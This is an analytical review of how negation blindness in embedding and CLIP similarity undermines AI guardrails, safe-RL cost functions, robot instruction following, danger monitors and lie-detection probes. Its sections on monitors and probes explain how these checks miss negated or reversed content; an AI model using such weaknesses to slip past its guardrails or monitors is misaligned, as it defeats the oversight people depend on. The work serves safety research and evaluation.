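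AWS advises customers not to define negative topics or exceptions when they write topic filters for its Bedrock service. Its documentation page *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* gives "All contents except medical information" as an example of what to avoid. AWS doesn't explain why or say whether the filter uses embeddings, so the advice fits the analysis above but isn't evidence that negation blindness is the reason for it.

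### Direct tests are scarce

To measure how negation affects a guardrail, researchers would need safe prompts that mention a harmful act in order to reject or prevent it. The nearest widely used test is XSTest, which checks whether guardrails refuse too much. It contains 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, according to *Safety for Whom?* (2026). *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that the safe prompts use alarming words in harmless ways, as in "kill a process", and have unsafe counterparts. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from words with several meanings.

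Some of the prompts contain a negation. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) give the example "How can I not bomb the test at school?", though the main difficulty there is probably still the word "bomb". They tested two guardrails built on language models, which wrongly flagged 10 and 12 of the 250 safe prompts (4.0% and 4.8%). They don't report errors on negated prompts separately, so all of these errors could involve negation, or none of them. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports an F1 score of 85.6% on XSTest for a much smaller trained classifier, also without separate results for negation. Neither study tested a guardrail that relies on cosine similarity.

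Benchmark labels can also be wrong. *GLiGuard* (2026) examined prompts that its classifier marked safe but the benchmark labelled harmful. Some were clearly benign, with words like "avoid" making the safe intent explicit. A guardrail that interprets the negation correctly loses points on these prompts, so anyone building a test of preventive questions would have to check the labels by hand.

The most direct evidence about matching with a threshold comes from semantic caches, which store past questions with their answers and return a stored answer when a new question is similar enough. A deny list applies the same test but blocks the request when there is a match.

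Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources*, tested a cache that reuses stored answers for similar questions, using 200 business questions at PayPal. For 146 of the questions, the stored answer was wrong, and 30 of those reversed the polarity of a stored question, for example by asking about a decline in revenue instead of growth. All 146 scored above the similarity threshold, so a cache that relied on similarity alone would have answered all of them incorrectly. Of the 54 questions that only reworded a stored one, 7 fell below the threshold. The cache gave no wrong answers in this test because it also checked properties such as polarity and the period a question referred to.

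The 100% failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. Rathore and colleagues deliberately chose questions that similarity alone would confuse, and developed the 30 reversals from only eight originals. Their examples also include antonyms, which may behave differently from "not". But the threshold in a working system did accept every reversal and reject some correct paraphrases, as the tests of text embeddings had suggested.

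The error rate is lower for questions that were not selected for difficulty. *TweakLLM* (2025) tested a common caching model on pairs of questions from the website Quora. At a threshold of 0.70, about 10% of the matches would have returned an unsuitable answer. This figure covers all errors, and the share due to negation is unknown.

Semantic routers, which send a request to one of several language models, can use the same comparison. According to another version of API7's documentation, AISIX has a router that uses the same embeddings and thresholds as its guardrail. There seem to be no published tests of how negation affects routers, or of how often it causes a guardrail to retrieve the wrong policy clause. The design of guardrails makes harm from negation blindness plausible, but its frequency in real use is unknown.

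### Can a classifier use a weak polarity signal?

A trained classifier can separate sentences that cosine similarity scores as nearly identical, because it can give a weak polarity signal a large weight. In the earlier toy example, "the valve is open" was at (10, 1) and "the valve is not open" was at (10, −1). If opening the valve is dangerous, logistic regression with weights 0 and 5 gives z = 5 for the first sentence and z = −5 for the second, which correspond to harm probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%.

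This reply is sound but incomplete. Some evidence suggests that real encoders provide such a signal: the linear classifier by Sammani and colleagues recognised negated captions almost perfectly from CLIP's internal states. However, a guardrail also has to know what the negation applies to. For example, "without disabling the smoke alarm" makes a request safer, while "without a smoke alarm" makes it more dangerous.

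A linear classifier can't correctly handle negation for both harmful acts and protective measures if the embedding marks polarity the same way in every sentence. Suppose polarity adds c to z in an affirmative sentence and −c in a negated one. Negating a harmful act should lower the probability of harm, which requires a positive c, but negating a protective measure should raise it, which requires a negative c.

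Tree-based classifiers can get around this because they can treat polarity differently depending on the topic. A linear classifier can also succeed if the embedding encodes what the sentence negates, not just that it contains a negation. Two of the tree-based classifiers tested by Ahmed and colleagues had about one percentage point higher recall than logistic regression, but the test included no negated prompts, so this difference isn't evidence for or against either possibility.

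A suitable test would use groups of four similarly worded prompts that affirm and negate a harmful act and a protective measure. It would compare cosine similarity, logistic regression and decision trees on the same embeddings from a fixed encoder. Researchers would reserve whole topics for testing so that a classifier couldn't succeed by memorising which phrases are dangerous. A classifier trained only on word counts would show how well the word "without" alone predicts the correct judgement. The main result would be the share of groups in which a method judges all four prompts correctly at the threshold used in practice.

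If tree-based classifiers succeed where logistic regression fails, the embedding contains a usable signal and the operator needs a better classifier. If both fail despite plenty of varied training examples, the encoder is more likely the problem, and labelling more prompts would probably help little.

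## Cost functions and robot policies that take constraints in plain language

A mishandled negation in a guardrail causes a wrong decision about one request, but in a cost function it can affect everything an agent learns, because training adjusts the agent's behaviour to the costs it receives over thousands of steps.

### The constrained decision problem

Safe reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a constrained Markov decision process. At each step t, the agent takes an action and receives a reward R_t and a cost c_t. Training looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that solves

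maximise E[Σ γᵗ R_t] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c_t] ≤ H

Here E is the average over episodes, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight, and H is the cost budget. Lou and colleagues solve this with a Lagrange multiplier α, which sets how heavily violations are penalised. The agent maximises its expected reward minus α times its expected cost. Training raises α while the cost exceeds H and lowers it otherwise.

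A false alarm in the cost function teaches the agent to avoid something harmless, and a missed violation leaves it free to do something forbidden. Raising α corrects neither error, because it only makes the agent follow the faulty costs more strictly.

### Similarity as a sign of violation

At the start of each episode, Lou and colleagues' program picks a constraint and GPT-3.5 condenses it. A small sentence encoder, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, turns the condensed constraint into a vector h_c. At every step, a program with fixed templates describes the agent's situation in words, and the same encoder turns the description into a vector h_o. The predicted cost is 1 when the similarity of h_c and h_o exceeds the threshold T.

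The tests used two simulated environments with 20 constraints each. In Hazard-World-Grid, the agent collects a ball, a box and a key on a grid with lava, water and grass, and the threshold T is 0.4. In SafetyGoal, a robot drives to a target while avoiding one of four types of hazard, and T is 0.55.

If the condensed constraint is still "do not step on lava", it matches "the agent stepped on lava" only because the encoder largely ignores the "not", which is the lucky error described earlier.

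On a grid with randomly scattered terrain, Lou and colleagues raised the F1 score of the predicted costs from 87.0% to 93.7% by fine-tuning the encoder. Most of the improvement came from recall, the share of real violations that the method caught, which rose from 86.6% to 98.0%. Precision rose only from 87.4% to 89.8%, so about one alarm in ten was still false. In some tasks, agents trained on these predicted costs broke the constraint less often than agents trained on the true costs. Lou and colleagues suggest that false alarms for risky but permitted moves made the agents more cautious.

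The condensing step also cut constraint violations from 6.8 to 3.2 per episode on a layout where lava covers everything except one winding path. Lou and colleagues credit the removal of ambiguity and unnecessary words. Removing a "not" may have helped too, but the comparison can't separate these effects.

They also tried asking a language model directly whether the agent had violated the constraint. Agents trained on GPT-4's answers became safer but did worse overall than agents trained on the similarity rule, and those trained on GPT-3.5's answers did worst. Both models are old, so a current one might well do better.

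### What the encoder's training rewards

To fine-tune the encoder, Lou and colleagues used pairs of condensed constraints with the vectors h₁ and h₂. The loss for one pair is

½ [Y − cos(h₁, h₂)]²

where Y is 1 if both constraints prohibit the same thing and 0 otherwise.

An encoder can reduce this loss to zero by representing only the hazard. Suppose it gives every constraint about lava one vector, every constraint about water another, and every constraint about grass a third, with all three at right angles to each other. Pairs with the same hazard then have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs a similarity of 0, which matches the labels. This encoder could also give "go to the lava" the same vector as "avoid the lava" without increasing the loss, because every text in the training pairs is a prohibition. Polarity would affect the loss only if the training data also included pairs like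 these two instructions, labeled 0.

The loss doesn't include descriptions of the agent's situation either, so it can't directly train the encoder to relate a rule to an event. One of Lou and colleagues' experiments supports this. They replaced the pre-trained encoder with an LSTM, an older type of network, and trained it from scratch on the same loss. It predicted costs very poorly, but when they supplied the true costs, the same LSTM worked well for identifying the constraint for the policy. It had evidently learned to distinguish the constraints but not to match them with situations.

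The fine-tuning probably helps because it separates lava from water and grass, which is all the test requires. Every test constraint is a prohibition, so a program that deleted "do not" from each one before embedding it could score just as well. The 93.7% therefore measures how well the method matches hazards, not whether it registers negation.

### The rule "stay on the grass"

Suppose a user gives the agent in Hazard-World-Grid the rule "stay on the grass". GPT-3.5 has to condense the rule to what the agent must not do, and the outcome depends on how it does so. The table shows three possible results. The costs follow from the method's design and are not measurements.

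| Condensed rule | Cost when the agent is on grass (should be 0) | Cost when the agent is on water (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|
| "Grass" | 1 | 0 |
| "Leaving the grass" | Probably 1 | Probably 0 |
| "Lava, water and bare floor" | 0 | 1 |

Only the last version works, and the language model needs to know every type of terrain in the environment to produce it. "Leaving the grass" correctly describes the prohibited behaviour, but the encoder would probably still place it closer to "the agent is on grass" than to "the agent is on water".

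With either of the other two versions, training would teach the agent to break the rule. An episode lasts up to 300 steps, so an agent that stays on the grass throughout can accumulate a predicted cost of 300. The ball, box and key are worth at most 6 points in total. If we ignore the discount γ, any α above 0.02 makes the penalty for obeying the rule through a full 300-step episode larger than the total reward the agent can earn.

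The predicted cost would not reveal the problem, because it would fall towards zero as the agent learned to keep off the grass, just as it does in successful training. Lou and colleagues could check their agents against true costs because their environments supply them. Someone who writes a new rule in plain language usually has no true cost function, since the method is meant to make one unnecessary.

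Reversing the decision for requirements could work here if the templates avoid negated sentences like "the agent is not on grass". But a component outside the similarity score would first have to classify "stay on the grass" as a requirement.

### Adding a yes/no verdict

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, extended this approach to several agents acting together. They found that similarity alone may not capture a constraint well enough. Their method, SMALL, therefore also prompts a language model, such as Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, with the constraint and the description of an agent's situation. The model answers whether the agent has violated the constraint. The predicted cost is

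ĉ = v × cos(constraint, description)

where v is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

Their grid environment contains texts that should be difficult for a negation-blind encoder. All 83 of its constraints allow lava and grass but forbid water, as in "Lava and grass are fine, but water is off-limits." An encoder that registers only the terrains in this sentence would match it with an agent on lava, even though lava is allowed. The template for a safe tile also contains a negation, "No hazards detected." However, Wang and colleagues don't report how accurately SMALL predicts costs for these texts. Since every constraint forbids water, an agent could also learn to avoid water without using the constraint.

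They measured the verdict's effect in another environment, where two simulated walking robots must reach targets while avoiding blue circles and each other. The table shows the average and spread of the results.

| Version of SMALL | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 11.62 ± 2.13 | 5.82 ± 4.24 |
| Without the yes/no verdict | 5.12 ± 1.46 | 4.78 ± 1.07 |
| Without fine-tuning the encoder | 6.33 ± 3.42 | 10.45 ± 3.94 |

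Without the verdict, the robots earned less than half the reward. Their cost was slightly lower, but the spreads overlap so much that this difference may be due to chance. The reward fell because, when the cost is just the similarity, the robots incur some cost at almost every step, even when they break no rule, and become too cautious. Lou and colleagues' threshold would remove many of these small costs, so the result doesn't show that their rule has the same problem. The constraints here are also all prohibitions, so the experiment shows that a verdict helps in general, but not that it helps with negation.

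Multiplying the two numbers can also make the cost too low when an agent breaks a requirement. Under "stay on the grass", a correct verdict of "no" cancels the false alarm for an agent on grass. When the agent steps into water, the verdict is "yes", but the cost only equals the similarity between the rule and a description of water. If that similarity is 0.2 and the similarity for "avoid the water" is 0.8, the cost of breaking the requirement is a quarter of the cost of breaking the prohibition. Using the verdict alone as the cost would avoid this.

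The verdict can also be wrong. Elkins and Chun found that open-source language models often endorsed prohibited actions, which is a reason to test a model on negated rules before relying on it.

### Training closeness to mean violation

Lou and colleagues' method assumes that a high similarity between a rule and a situation means the rule is violated. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Trajectory*, instead train their encoders so that high similarity indicates a violation. Their method, TTCT, uses a text encoder for the constraint and a separate encoder for the trajectory, the sequence of the agent's states and actions so far. They trained both encoders on trajectories paired with constraints that those trajectories violate, using a contrastive loss like CLIP's and a second loss that raises the similarity at the step where the violation happens and lowers it at all earlier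 steps.

This training should place "don't touch the lava" near trajectories that touch lava, even though a trajectory contains no words. It can treat requirements the same way. One of the constraints requires the agent to stay at least 0.25 from a hazard, and training should place it near trajectories that come closer. The encoder doesn't need to infer what a constraint forbids if the training data already pair it with violations.

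Dong and colleagues wrote more than 200 constraints, many of which depend on what happened earlier. Some limit how often the agent may touch lava, and others forbid lava only after the agent has walked through water. On test pairs, TTCT's similarity score separated violations from non-violations with an AUC of 98%. At the best threshold, TTCT caught 98.2% of violations with a precision of 80.8%, so about one in five of the pairs it flagged were not violations.

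Dong and colleagues split the data at random by pairs, so a constraint in the test set may also have appeared in training with a different trajectory. The scores therefore don't measure how well TTCT handles a new constraint, or a familiar one with its polarity reversed. Their distance constraints could be used to test reversed polarity, because some require the agent to keep away from an object and others forbid it from staying too far away, but they don't report results for these opposites separately.

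They then trained agents with three safe reinforcement learning algorithms. The table shows how often the agents violated their constraint.

| Environment and algorithm | True costs | TTCT | TTCT without costs for earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 61% | 28% | 56% |
| Grid, CPPO-PID | 40% | 28% | 52% |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 58% | 48% | 43% |
| Robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 26% | 19% | 35% |
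| Robot, CPPO-PID | 35% | 11% | 29% |
| Robot, FOCOPS | 41% | 10% | 23% |

Predicted costs can work better than true costs here because they begin before a violation. The true cost function penalises the agent only at the moment of violation, which also ends the episode. TTCT also assigns smaller costs to the steps leading up to it, so the agent learns sooner which actions are risky. When Dong and colleagues removed these smaller costs, violations rose in five of the six cases. The low violation rates therefore partly reflect more frequent feedback, and are weak evidence of how well TTCT captures the meaning of the constraints.

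### Rewards from CLIP

CLIP can score a camera image against a sentence, so a designer doesn't need a program that describes the scene in words. *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) used this score as the reward for a simulated humanoid robot. Each prompt described a posture the robot should reach, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The robot learned five of eight tasks with a 100% success rate, including kneeling and doing the splits, but never learned to stand on one leg or cross its arms.

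They improved the reward by adding a second caption for the neutral state, here "a humanoid robot". Their method partly projects the image's vector onto the line between the two captions' vectors, which reduces the influence of everything unrelated to the difference between them. In principle, the captions could be "a road with a collision" and "a road without a collision". The reward would then depend heavily on CLIP's polarity signal, which Alshehri and colleagues found to be weak.

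Safe driving is harder to describe than a posture because so many different scenes count as safe. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *LORD*, therefore describe the outcome to avoid and reward the car for being unlike it:

r = 1 − cos(observation, "a collision is happening")

Their reason is that "drive safely" is vague while a collision is concrete. They don't mention negation, but the formula avoids the problem because the minus sign replaces "not", so CLIP only has to recognise a collision. If the formula instead rewarded similarity to "no collision is happening", and CLIP treated collisions as it treated the objects in Alshehri and colleagues' "no X" test, a crash would earn a higher reward than an empty road.

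Ye and colleagues trained cars in a highway simulator and tested them in denser traffic. CLIP scored observations given as images, and other encoders scored those given as short videos or text descriptions. For comparison, they also rewarded similarity to a sentence about driving safely. The table shows how many of 17 test drives in the densest traffic ended without a collision, calculated from the paper's percentages.

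| Observation | Reward for being unlike a collision | Reward for resembling safe driving |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 11 | 5 |
| Video | 14 | 10 |
| Text | 10 | 4 |

Describing the collision worked better with every kind of observation. But a car that received the same fixed reward for every step it survived, with no language involved, completed 9 of 17 drives. The image and text versions did only slightly better, and with so few drives even the video version's lead is uncertain. The comparison favours concrete goals over vague ones, but it provides no direct evidence about negation because Ye and colleagues didn't test a negated goal.

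Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-RL*, object that a car also needs guidance towards good states. They combine two captions:

R = ½ cos(image, positive goal) − ½ cos(image, negative goal)

The negative goal is "two cars have collided with each other on the road", and the positive goal is "the road is clear with no car accidents", which contains the kind of negation that CLIP handles badly. If the "no" has little effect on CLIP's embedding, the positive goal partly rewards accidents and weakens the penalty from the negative goal.

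Suppose the negative goal has a value of 0.8 along a direction in the vector space that stands for collisions. If the positive goal has a value of 0 there, a collision lowers the reward by 0.40 times its strength in the image. If the words "car accidents" give the positive goal a value of 0.3, this factor falls to ½ (0.8 − 0.3), or 0.25. A collision still lowers the reward, but by over a third less. Huang and colleagues prove that maximising R leads the car towards the positive goal and away from the negative one. Their proof assumes that the embeddings accurately capture the meaning of images and goals, and negation blindness violates this assumption.

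Small errors in R could matter in this system. Huang and colleagues limit R to the range from −0.03 to 0, rescale it to between 0 and 1, and multiply it by the maximum speed to get a target speed for the car. A change of 0.015 in R can therefore change the target by half the maximum speed.

In the CARLA driving simulator, VLM-RL had a collision rate 10.5% lower than the best earlier methods and a route completion rate 104.6% higher. These figures are for the complete system, whose reward also depends on the car's speed, lane position and direction, so they don't show what either caption contributes. A direct test would replace the positive goal with "the road is clear" and leave everything else unchanged.

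### Policies that receive the negated instruction

A robot can also receive the instruction directly, without a separate cost function. Vision-language-action models convert camera images and an instruction into robot movements. A single network processes the words and images together, and no similarity score decides what the robot does, so these models are not dual encoders. If such a model ignores a negation, a cosine threshold cannot be the cause.

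*Tell Robot What Not to Do*, from October 2026, tests these models on NegaBench, a simulated benchmark with ten scenarios. The instructions exclude an object, a property, a relative position or size, a destination, or a combination of these. An attempt succeeds only if the robot completes the task and respects the exclusion. After training on ordinary instructions, the model π0.5 succeeded in 92.77% of attempts with affirmative instructions but only 2.60% with negated ones. Two other models, π0 and GR00T, succeeded in 15.40% and 1.05% of attempts with negated instructions.

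Many scenarios offer only two or three options, so a robot that chose at random would respect the exclusion fairly often. A success rate of 2.60% suggests that π0.5 tends to do what the instruction excludes. When told to put a bowl, but not the stainless-steel one, in the microwave, the same model failed in all 50 attempts on a real robot arm.

The researchers' remedy, NegaAlign, leaves the original model unchanged and inserts small trainable layers in the middle of its vision-language network. Each layer compresses the instruction into 224 numbers for its content and 32 for its polarity. From the content, it computes a change Δh that should turn the representation of a negated instruction into that of a permitted affirmative one. From the polarity, it computes a gate g between 0 and 1. The layer then updates the representation h of each word:

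h_new = h + g Δh

Training pushes g towards 1 for negated instructions and towards 0 for affirmative ones, so ordinary instructions pass through almost unchanged.

The training data link each negated instruction to permitted and excluded alternatives. For "place any food except the chips on the plate", the permitted alternatives are placing the fries and placing the hamburger, and the excluded one is placing the chips. The original model processes the same scene once with a permitted instruction and once with an excluded one, and the difference shows which parts of the image matter. NegaAlign then learns to represent those parts under the negated instruction as the original model does under the permitted one.

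This second step is essential. When the researchers prevented the image representations from using the text, the model's actions were almost the same for permitted and excluded instructions. When they trained the new layers without aligning the image representations, the model succeeded on only 21.35% of negated instructions.

The table compares NegaAlign with two alternatives for π0.5.

| Method | Affirmative instructions | Negated instructions |
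|---|---|---|
| Training on ordinary instructions only | 92.77% | 2.60% |
| Rewriting the instruction affirmatively | 71.58% | 55.70% |
| Training on demonstrations of negated tasks | 91.41% | 88.60% |
| NegaAlign | 92.51% | 88.45% |

NegaAlign needed no demonstrations of negated tasks and took 4.6 hours of training, compared with 179.9 hours for the version that used them. The gains were smaller for the other two models, which reached 63.30% (π0) and 57.75% (GR00T). On the real robot arm, π0.5's success with negated instructions rose from 12.4% to 88.8%. It put the right bowl in the microwave in 48 of 50 attempts, but failed in 13 of 50 when asked for tableware other than the knife. It still handed over the knife when explicitly asked for it, so it had not simply learned to avoid knives.

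In the rewriting baseline, a separate model uses the camera image to turn each instruction into an affirmative command. It changed "place any food except the chips on the plate" to "place any food on the plate", which drops the exclusion, and it left both negations in an instruction about dumbbells. The rewriting model was Qwen3-VL-2B, and Cai and colleagues reported that a model of that family and size did no better than chance on NegVQA. The 55.70% is therefore weak evidence against rewriting in general, since a stronger model would probably make fewer such mistakes. Rewriting also lowered success on affirmative instructions, because the small model rewrote those too.

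The main limitation of NegaAlign's results is that the model appears to have been tested on the same negated instructions it was trained on, 13 in simulation and five on the real robot. During training, "the drink that is not red" always meant the green one, so the model could have learned the phrase as another name for the green drink. The study reports no test with new negated instructions, such as one that excludes the green drink or offers a blue one as the alternative.

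Each instruction asks the robot to do something, with an exception. None is a pure prohibition, such as "do not open the drawer." A pure prohibition has no permitted alternative for NegaAlign to imitate, and it may have to hold while the robot carries out many other tasks.

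## Monitors that score closeness to a description of danger

Similarity-based monitors start from a description of danger, whereas the cost functions of Lou and colleagues and Dong and colleagues start from a rule about what an agent must not do. Two researchers tested similarity-based monitoring with CLIP in three studies from 2026, and their conclusions differed across the studies.

### How a camera frame becomes a danger score

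Tetteh and Fleming use a "frozen" CLIP, meaning they don't train it any further, and compare frames from a simulator with eight captions. In a racing simulator, the four safe captions include "the racecar is centered on the track and driving safely", and the four danger captions include "the car is colliding with obstacles". Let s₊ be a frame's average cosine similarity to the safe captions and s₋ its average similarity to the danger captions. The danger score c and the margin m are

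c = (1 + s₋) / 2

m = s₊ − s₋

A third number, the confidence κ, measures how far the margin is from zero:

κ = |2 / (1 + e^(−100m)) − 1|

Margins of 0.02 and −0.02 both give a κ of 0.76. In the first-person view of the race track, the margin was positive at 99% of steps, so a falling κ there means the safe captions' lead is shrinking.

During training, the similarity to the safe captions, weighted by κ, adds a small bonus to the agent's reward. The danger score, averaged over many steps, adjusts the penalty multiplier α. LORD and VLM-RL, by contrast, use CLIP only to shape the reward.

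### Does the score rise before a collision?

The simulators record a cost only once the car hits something, so a danger score that rises earlier could give a useful warning. *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, June 2026) shows one drive in which the score rises several steps before the first collision cost. It also reports a weak rank correlation (0.19) between the score and the probability of a collision.

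In September, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reported a direct test of whether the scores warn of collisions. Tetteh and Fleming recorded 180 drives on the race track for each of two training methods. For every step without contact, they checked whether a collision followed within a set number of steps, from 1 to 40. A score that gave warning would be higher before collisions, with an AUC above 50%. All 96 AUC values lay between 14.9% and 49.7%, so the scores tended to be lower before a collision. This is much stronger evidence than one drive and a weak correlation.

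An AUC far below 50% still carries information, because an operator could treat a low score as the warning. But much of that information reflected differences between drives. When the researchers standardised the scores within each drive, the lowest AUC was 32.2%.

The two studies' findings on safety also conflict. The table shows how often cars trained with and without CLIP had a "catastrophe" in three settings of the MetaDrive driving simulator. A catastrophe is an episode in which the collision cost exceeded four times the budget.

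| MetaDrive setting | June, without CLIP | June, with CLIP | September, without CLIP | September, with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 35% | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 41% | 26% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Hard | 33% | 31% | 31.6% | 19.4% |

The clear improvement was on Medium in the earlier evaluation and on Hard in the later one, which used more test episodes and fixed the traffic that the simulator had previously randomised at every reset. Results also varied by chance between training runs. Two groups of cars that Tetteh and Fleming trained separately with the same settings differed by 7 to 8 percentage points, not far below the 12-point improvement on Hard.

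The June study described its test scenarios as held out from training, but the simulator selects a scenario by dividing its number by the size of the training pool and taking the remainder. Scenario 10,000 therefore becomes scenario 0, whether the pool contains 100 scenarios or 10,000. Both studies measured driving in scenarios from the training pool.

The improvement on Hard can't have come from the danger score's effect on the multiplier. On the race track, the average danger score was 0.624. The method subtracts a reference level of 0.5 and multiplies the result by 0.01, which leaves about 0.0012. It adds this to the difference between the collision cost and the budget, and that difference had a median size of 15.2. Replaying the recorded updates without the danger score changed the multiplier by at most 0.00036 in any run. Averaging would make even a perfect detector ineffective, because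 a mean over thousands of steps doesn't preserve which steps came just before a collision.

That leaves the reward bonus, which may have made the cars safer partly by making them less active. On Hard, 28.6% of episodes with CLIP had no collision cost but also little reward, compared with 5.2% without it. The race-track results have a similar problem. In June, the method averaged a reward of only 0.06 from driving. It appeared to be the only method that combined low cost with a substantial reward because its reported average of 31.8 included the CLIP bonus. None of the policies tested in September completed the first of the track's seven stages.

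### What the score responds to

For *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, published in October, Tetteh and Fleming recorded drives by policies that never received the score, so it couldn't influence the driving. They analysed 130 collisions in 180 drives, comparing the moments before each collision with collision-free moments from the same drive. The confidence κ was lower from about 20 steps before contact, so the images contain some early information, but it doesn't seem to be about the hazard. κ dropped by 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest hazard was far away, but by only 0.34 when it was close, which could be due to chance.

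The researchers think this happens because the captions all describe a similar scene, a racecar on a track. When the car drifts off course, its camera shows less of that scene, so the similarity falls before any barrier comes into view. A score that averaged all eight captions, without separating safe from dangerous, retained 73% of the effect, which supports this explanation.

Some captions in these studies contain a negation, such as "without collisions" in a safe caption for the race track and "no imminent collision" in an alternative list for MetaDrive. With that list, the catastrophe rate on Hard was 20.4%, compared with 19.4% with the default list and 22.2% with a generic list, neither of which negates a hazard in its safe captions. The lists also differ in many other words, so the June and September studies show at most how sensitive the results are to wording, and don't show negation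 blindness itself.

The October study does isolate negation. Tetteh and Fleming replaced the four safe captions with negated ones, such as "the racecar is not centered on the track and is not driving safely", and scored the same frames again. They repeated this with absurd and unrelated captions. The table shows how each group's average similarity changed before a collision, and how closely it followed the similarity for the original safe captions over a drive.

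| Captions | Change before a collision, in standard deviations | Correlation with the safe captions |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | −0.53 | 1.00 |
| Safe, negated | −0.51 | 0.95 |
| Danger | −0.23 (could be chance) | 0.90 |
| Absurd ("the racecar is made of cheese") | −0.36 (could be chance) | 0.74 |
| Unrelated ("a bowl of fruit on a wooden table") | +0.44 | −0.26 |

Before a collision, CLIP's similarity to the negated captions fell almost exactly as much as its similarity to the original captions. It should have risen if CLIP registered the negations, because the negated captions become more accurate as the car nears a collision. This is a direct measurement of negation blindness in a safety score, although one of the four rewrites changed more than a "not", turning "without collisions" into "is colliding".

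Negation is only part of the problem, though. The danger captions describe the opposite of safe driving without using "not", yet their scores still had a correlation of 0.90 with those of the safe captions. CLIP responded mostly to the scene and only weakly to how the captions described it. If both groups' scores vary equally, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − 0.90), or 20% of the variance of either score. With the negated captions as the danger group, it would be 2(1 − 0.95), or 10%. Describing danger directly would therefore double the variance of the margin, but from a low level.

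A different encoder might do better. The negation test used a small version of CLIP (ViT-B/32), in which safe captions were on average as similar to danger captions as to one another (0.883). A larger version (ViT-L/14) separated the groups better, with a similarity of 0.794 between them, and its danger score rose by 0.84 standard deviations before collisions. The small version's danger score also rose before collisions, by 0.39, when the researchers used two short labels, "safe driving conditions" and "driving danger or imminent collision", instead of the eight captions. Danger scores may therefore rise before a collision for some combinations of model and captions. The study doesn't establish whether the larger model responds to the hazard or registers negation.

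The camera position also matters. Across ten policies on the race track, only the first-person view gave a clear signal. In another simulated environment, only the two overhead views did, so a monitor that works in one installation may fail in another.

The researchers also tested whether training needs a meaningful confidence score. In MetaDrive's Hard setting, cars trained without CLIP had a catastrophe rate of 28.1%, and cars trained with the real κ had a rate of 19.2%. When κ was fixed at 0.85 regardless of what the camera showed, the rate was 17.6%. So a fall in collisions after adding a monitor is weak evidence that the monitor detects danger. Developers can run the same check by replacing their score with a constant.

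### Comparing an answer with a reference

Text monitors can treat closeness as a sign of safety instead of danger. For example, an operator might compare a medical chatbot's answers with approved reference answers and flag any that are too different. Negation blindness makes this kind of monitor miss errors, while it can cause false alarms in a monitor that looks for descriptions of danger.

Suppose the reference answer is "Patients with kidney disease should not take ibuprofen." Dropping the "not" makes the advice dangerous but keeps seven of the eight words, while the correct answer "Avoid ibuprofen if you have kidney disease" shares only three words with the reference. As in Cao's polar-bear example, a similarity threshold low enough to accept the correct answer would probably accept the dangerous one too.

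Longer answers make this worse. Imagine that the vector of a ten-sentence answer is the average of ten sentence vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another. If one sentence changes to its negation, with a similarity of 0.94 to the original as in Cao's example, the whole answer still has a similarity of

(9 × 1 + 0.94) / 10 = 0.994

If the chatbot instead paraphrases every sentence, each with a similarity of 0.82, the similarity of the whole answer is only 0.82. Real sentences in one answer are related, and encoders don't simply average them. Even so, a single "not" should affect the similarity less as the text around it grows.

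*This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) measured this problem in metrics that score generated text against a reference. It used DEMETR, a collection of machine translations with deliberately inserted errors, to measure each metric's sensitivity, which is higher the more an error lowers the score. The table compares cosine similarity between all-mpnet-base-v2 embeddings with BLEURT-20, a metric trained to predict human ratings.

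| Error in the translation | Cosine similarity | BLEURT-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Meaning negated | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Word replaced by its antonym | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Numbers replaced | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Reversing the meaning of the translation changed cosine similarity about one seventh as much as replacing the translation with unrelated text. BLEURT-20 was hardly more sensitive to negation, even though BLEURT metrics process both texts with one network and don't rely on cosine similarity. Replacing the numbers had even less effect than negation, so this kind of monitor could also miss a wrong dose.

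Anschütz and colleagues then fine-tuned the embedding model on negated and paraphrased sentences, which raised its sensitivity to negation from 0.14 to 0.65. Its sensitivity to changed numbers stayed very low, at 0.02, and its average score on search tasks fell from 43.1 to 36.1. The lower search score is acceptable in a monitor that isn't also used for search, but the monitor would still need a separate check for numbers.

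### Probes that read a language model's internal state

An operator who runs the language model can also monitor its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A linear probe is a linear classifier that gives activations h the score w · h, where the weights w are learned from labelled examples. Researchers have trained such probes to tell true statements from false ones, partly in the hope of detecting when a model lies. Results on these probes show that a monitor trained without negations can label true negated statements false and false ones true. Cosine similarity also relies on a dot product, but these results are not evidence about the output of embedding models, because probes use learned weights and a language model's internal activations.

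Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested nonlinear probes (small neural networks) on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. They trained the probes on true and false statements about subjects such as animals and cities, almost none of which contained a negation. The probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts, depending on the layer they read, but only 37% to 41% of negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun," compared with about 50% for guessing.

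A probe that ignored "not" would get about 18% of the negated statements right, because it had misjudged the originals of those statements. The actual scores fell between that and chance, so the negation changed some verdicts but too few. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on negated facts rose to only 53% to 60%.

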